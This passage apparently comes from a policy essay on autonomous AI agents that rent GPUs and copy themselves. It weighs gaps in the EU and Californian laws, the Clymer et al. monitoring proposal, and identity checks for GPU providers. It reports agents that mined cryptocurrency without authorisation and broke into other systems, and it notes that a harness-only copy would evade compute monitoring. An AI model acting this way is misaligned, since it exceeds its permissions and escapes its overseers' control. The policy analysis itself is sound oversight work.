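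The Californian law makes a company's own promises enforceable but lets the company decide much of what it promises. If a developer removes replication from its thresholds, the state can't penalise it for ignoring the old threshold. The developer must still address any catastrophic risk the law defines, which generally means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The harm from a rogue copy that runs up a $20,000 GPU bill is far below that level.

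Neither law applies to the small models that are easiest to copy. At six training operations per parameter per token, a model with 27 billion parameters would have to train on about 62 trillion tokens to pass the European threshold, and on ten times as many to pass California's. Both laws also put these duties on developers, so someone who downloads an open model, puts it in a harness and gives it a wallet usually has no frontier-developer duties under either law.

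### Minimum safeguards for agents inside AI companies

In April 2025, researchers from American, Canadian and Chinese institutions proposed more specific duties for companies whose agents do AI research. Their paper, *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025), reports on a two-day workshop of 20 experts and calls for certain safeguards to be in place before agents reach either of two levels of ability.

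| By the time agents can... | Developers should already... |
|---|---|
| Automate most of a company's research and engineering | Understand how their systems are trained and tested, and be able to detect agents seriously misusing computing power |
| Dramatically speed up progress towards catastrophic abilities | Quickly tell their government about new catastrophic risks, and protect their software from theft by people or AI |

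A company reaches the first level when going without agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers would. This is hard to measure because no company will run the experiment.

Agents reach the other level if they could gain catastrophic abilities within about a year, with little human help and "little compute", which the paper defines as less than 100 times what leading developers use for training. Taken literally, this would allow about $90 billion of computing, based on the estimate that Grok 4 cost almost $900 million to train. Clymer and colleagues may have meant a hundredth of the usual amount, or roughly $9 million. The difference matters because many companies and governments could afford $9 million.

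The recommendation on computing power is the most relevant to agents with GPUs. A developer should know if its agents start an unauthorised training run or use large amounts of computing power to look for ways around its safety measures. Clymer and colleagues suggest monitoring, limits on the computing power each experiment can use, and a plan for restricting or shutting down suspicious agents. These measures should work even if the agents try to defeat them, unless the developer has strong evidence that the agents can be trusted.

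The incidents over the next 18 months suggest this was good advice. The ROME team learned of the mining only from a firewall alert, and OpenAI let its hacking test continue after an early warning. But limiting each experiment's computing might not have helped OpenAI much, because its agents used the computing they already had to break into other systems.

The proposal also focuses on "egregious" misuse involving large amounts of computing power. This reduces false alarms, but a copy of only the harness uses so little computing power that a developer could follow the recommendation and still miss it. The recommendations are not binding, and Clymer and colleagues describe their thresholds as tools for communication rather than triggers for action.

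### Should identity checks be mandatory?

Supporters of mandatory identity checks can argue that voluntary ones are weak because a provider that asks for a passport loses customers to one that asks only for a card or some USDC. A law would remove the advantage of asking for less, at least within one country. It would also help an investigator who finds a rogue agent on a rented machine. The provider could give the investigator a verified name instead of a wallet address, and the account holder could often shut down the agent's other machines too.

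The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents cloud and hosting companies, asked the US government to withdraw its 2024 proposal. It argued that a provider can't tell which customers are foreign without checking everyone, including Americans. It also thought the proposal's definition of covered services was vague enough to include blogging sites. The government estimated that each check would take 20 minutes and cost $39, but the coalition cited a survey that found banks spent $500 to $4,500 on each review.

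The banks' figures are a poor guide because banks investigate where a customer's money comes from, while a GPU provider would mainly have to verify the customer's identity. Even $39 is a lot for small customers. It is more than five times the cost of the $7 fine-tuning job, though a regular customer would pay it only once. The government's estimates of the total cost to industry ranged widely, from $270,672 to $171.7 million.

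Privacy is a stronger objection to identity checks than cost. A provider that checks identities has to store the records, and at some providers SemiAnalysis's testers could see other customers' information. A law that made those same companies collect copies of passports could create a new target for thieves. The 2024 proposal would have reduced this danger, but not removed it, by requiring providers to protect the records and not requiring national identification numbers.

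Some customers would also switch to providers in other countries. After India's order in 2022, several large VPN companies, including ExpressVPN and NordVPN, removed their servers from the country. A GPU provider would have less reason to leave, because it doesn't sell privacy, and its data centers are harder to move than a few rented servers. But its customers can switch providers in minutes, and an agent could use a machine in any country.

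The coalition's best evidence comes from a committee that advises the US president on telecommunications security. In 2023, it concluded that identity checks on foreign customers would be unlikely to reduce abuse of American servers. The committee consists largely of industry executives, whose companies would have had to pay for the checks. Still, its conclusion fits what is known about leaked keys, which let thieves use the accounts of customers who have already passed the checks.

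A government could spare small customers by checking only large ones, but many harmful uses need little computing power. The table compares several of these uses with the threshold in the November rule, counting an A100 as about 5,000 units.

| Use | Hardware | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of only the harness and instructions | An ordinary server | None |
| A copy of Qwen3.6-27B | One A100 | 0.04% |
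| A copy of GLM-5.2 | 13 H100s | 1.7% |
| One of METR's agents speeding up model training | 32 H100s | 4.3% |
| Everything a customer can rent below the threshold | 750 H100s | 100% |

Running at 40% of full speed, 750 H100s would take about 53 years to match the computing used to train Grok 4. A threshold at this level can therefore catch any serious attempt to train a frontier model, but it would miss about 2,400 copies of Qwen. Lowering it to one GPU would catch those copies, but it would also cover every student and small business that rents a GPU, even briefly.

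On balance, the case for mandatory checks is good for large rentals but weak for small ones. A customer who spends over $1 million a month can afford a thorough check, and the provider has probably done most of it already. For small rentals, confirming a payment method and a working phone number would cost little and give the provider someone to call. Neither check would reveal that an agent had gone beyond its instructions.

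A rule aimed at agents would have to apply when the agent places an order, not just when the customer opens the account. For example, a government could require providers to let customers set an end time for each rental and cap the account's total spending at a level that an API key can't raise. Both controls would work without the provider knowing whether a person or a program placed the order. They would protect honest operators from mistakes and stolen keys, but a criminal operator could set the cap high.
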